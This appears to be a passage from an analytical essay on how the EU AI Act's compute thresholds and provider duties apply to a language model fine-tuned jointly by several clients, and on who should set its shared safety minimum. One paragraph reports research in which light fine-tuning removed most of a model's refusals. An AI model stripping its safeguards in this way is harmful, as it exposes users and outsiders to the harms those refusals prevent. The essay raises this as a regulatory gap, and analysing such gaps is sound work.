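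Suppose 50 clients each train the shared model with 1% of the original computation. Each client is far below the one-third threshold, but together they use 50%. Nobody becomes the provider of the merged model if the compute counts separately for each client, but if it counts together, the group passes the threshold with its 34th client.

The guidelines don't address this case, but several passages favour adding the contributions together:

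- The threshold refers to the computation used for "the modification", and a federation releases one modified model.
- For ordinary general-purpose models, training compute means all the computation that directly contributes to updates of the model's parameters. Every merged update does so.
- When a developer merges or averages several models, the compute behind all of them counts towards the total. The Commission gives this rule only for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, so applying it here is an analogy.

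The argument for counting each client separately is that the guidelines refer to "a downstream modifier", and each client is a separate organisation that trains on its own data for its own reasons. This argument is weak if the clients share a coordinator, a contract and a release, but it would be stronger if they published their adapters independently and a third party merged them.

Adding the clients' compute together seems the better reading, and it would most likely make the coordinator the provider. The exact total could still be hard to settle. If the server rejected 17 of the 50 clients' updates as suspicious, the remaining 33 would account for 33%, just under the one-third threshold. The Commission also accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%. If the true figure were 30% below the estimate, it would still exceed one third for an estimate of 50%, but not for an estimate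 of 34%.

But if the original developer runs the federation, it remains responsible no matter how little compute the clients add, because further training by the developer or on its behalf counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

In practice, a group that only fine-tunes a model is very unlikely to reach the threshold. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 2.5 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens. By its approximation, compute is

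$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens} = 6 \times 2.5\times10^{9} \times 12\times10^{12} = 1.8\times10^{23}$$

operations. For a fixed model, a third of the compute means a third of the tokens, or 4 trillion. The hospital, the bank and the software firm have 10,000 examples between them. At 500 tokens each, they would have to go through all their data 800,000 times. In the case with 50 clients, each would need to train on 120 billion tokens.

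Training can damage safety with far less compute. Guo and colleagues undid most of the refusals of a model with 8 billion parameters by training it for five passes over 100 ordinary examples. At 500 tokens per example, that would take about $1.2\times10^{16}$ operations. When a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission's substitute threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, almost three million times as much.

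Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guide by compliance professionals, make the general point that a threshold based on compute can miss modifications that use little compute but greatly change a model's behaviour. But even judged by its effect instead of its compute, a loss of refusals in a small model may not count as a significant change under the guidelines, because it doesn't make the model more general or obviously more capable, and "systemic risk" in the Act refers to the most advanced models. A merged model could therefore become much less safe without anyone becoming its provider under the Act.

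Endal and colleagues describe two ways to handle the uncertainty. A cautious organisation documents every modification as a provider would, while a pragmatic one does so only when the modification clearly changes the model's behaviour or risk, or meets the compute threshold. The cautious approach suits a federation better. It adds little work because a modifier's duties cover only the modification. The clients will also need the same records if they disagree about what went wrong.

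### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed some of them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Transparency, for example telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | In force since August 2026 |
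| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as assessing borrowers | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The first row has one exception. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Endal and colleagues point out that it is therefore unclear what someone who modifies such a model has to do now.

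None of the duties in force sets a minimum for refusals in an ordinary general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate safety, mitigate those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

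Models much smaller than that can still count as general-purpose. The Commission's indicative threshold is $10^{23}$ operations, and its worked examples include seven language models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, six of which exceed it. Many federated experiments use models of about this size. The three clients' model could therefore fall under the documentation duties while its safety floor remained entirely a private agreement.

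A large joint project would face stricter rules. AI World's *EU AI development as a federated design problem* (2026) discusses proposals to train an advanced European model on computers in many places, and predicts that such a model would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. Dividing the work wouldn't prevent this. If 50 partners each contributed $3\times10^{23}$ operations to one merged model, the total would be $1.5\times10^{25}$, which is above the threshold. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) warns that a risky model could still fall below the threshold, because compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

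Much of Woisetschläger and colleagues' analysis concerns Article 10 of the Act, which covers the quality of training data and checking it for bias. Article 10 is the duty that fits federated learning worst, but it applies to high-risk systems, so it doesn't take effect until December 2027 at the earliest. The group should still plan for it if the hospital or the bank intends to use the model for a high-risk purpose, because the clients' data would be hard to document later.

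Clients can have duties of their own, whoever provides the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a model and a system built on it can have different providers, each with obligations. If the bank puts the merged model into a chatbot for its customers, it will probably be the provider of that chatbot and have to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system.

The Commission is an outside body that, since 2 August 2026, has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other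 providers' models. A client that suspected its coordinator of breaking the Act could presumably use one of these. But the Commission enforces the Act, and wouldn't step in merely because a model had missed the limit in the clients' own contract.

The United States appears to have no rule written for jointly trained models, and nowhere else appears to have one that says which member of a federation is responsible for the merged model. General law on contracts, privacy and negligence still applies. The agreement between the clients therefore matters even more outside the EU, but it can bind only the clients, not the people the model might harm.

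### Whose minimum is it?

A common minimum also raises a question of legitimacy, because it applies to everyone who uses the shared model, including people who had no say in it and may disagree with the values behind it.

The objection is strongest when the clients work in different countries. Someone has to choose the harmful requests, write the labels and train the judge, and each step involves opinions about what people should be able to ask. Advice about contraception, criticism of a religion or a question about leaving an abusive family may be ordinary in one place and forbidden in another. If most clients come from one culture, their idea of harm goes into the test. Calling that idea a safety standard gives it priority over every other aim, so the minority can't bargain over it. Because the clients share one model, a clinic that needs different answers can't simply opt out.

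Supporters of a common floor can reply that some standards don't depend on anyone's preferences. Experts with opposite politics should reach the same result when they check whether a piece of code breaks into a system, a recipe produces a poison or an answer reveals a real patient's record. Many of the possible victims are also outside the group of clients. The software firm may accept a risk to itself, but that doesn't entitle it to impose the risk on the bank's customers. The model also wouldn't be neutral without a floor, because it would still have the refusals its original developer chose, altered by whichever clients had the most data.

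The reply shows that a minimum needn't be arbitrary, but an expert can establish only what an answer would enable someone to do, not whether the model should give it. The software firm wants its exploit because it works, and the hospital's doctors need the lethal dose to be correct. In both cases everyone agrees about the facts, but the clients disagree about whether the model should refuse, because they have different users and weigh the loss of legitimate uses differently.

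This is a good reason to keep the common floor narrow. It should cover behaviour, such as helping to make a chemical weapon, that experts can verify risks serious harm to outsiders and that no client legitimately needs. Clients that want more caution can add filters to their own copies. For disputed topics such as exploits, the group could keep the shared model cautious and give the software firm a separate adapter, on terms that limit who may use it.

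The clients could use independent judges to find out how much their standards overlap. Suppose panels from three countries label 300 answers without seeing each other's verdicts, and all three agree on 240. Those 240 would be a reasonable basis for the common test. Some of the other 60 may reflect different values, and a single standard for those would impose one group's view on another. Others may arise because only one panel recognises a local slur or a phrase that fraudsters use in its language, so the clients shouldn't discard the 60 automatically. The panels would need to explain their verdicts to each other before the group decides which disagreements are about values.
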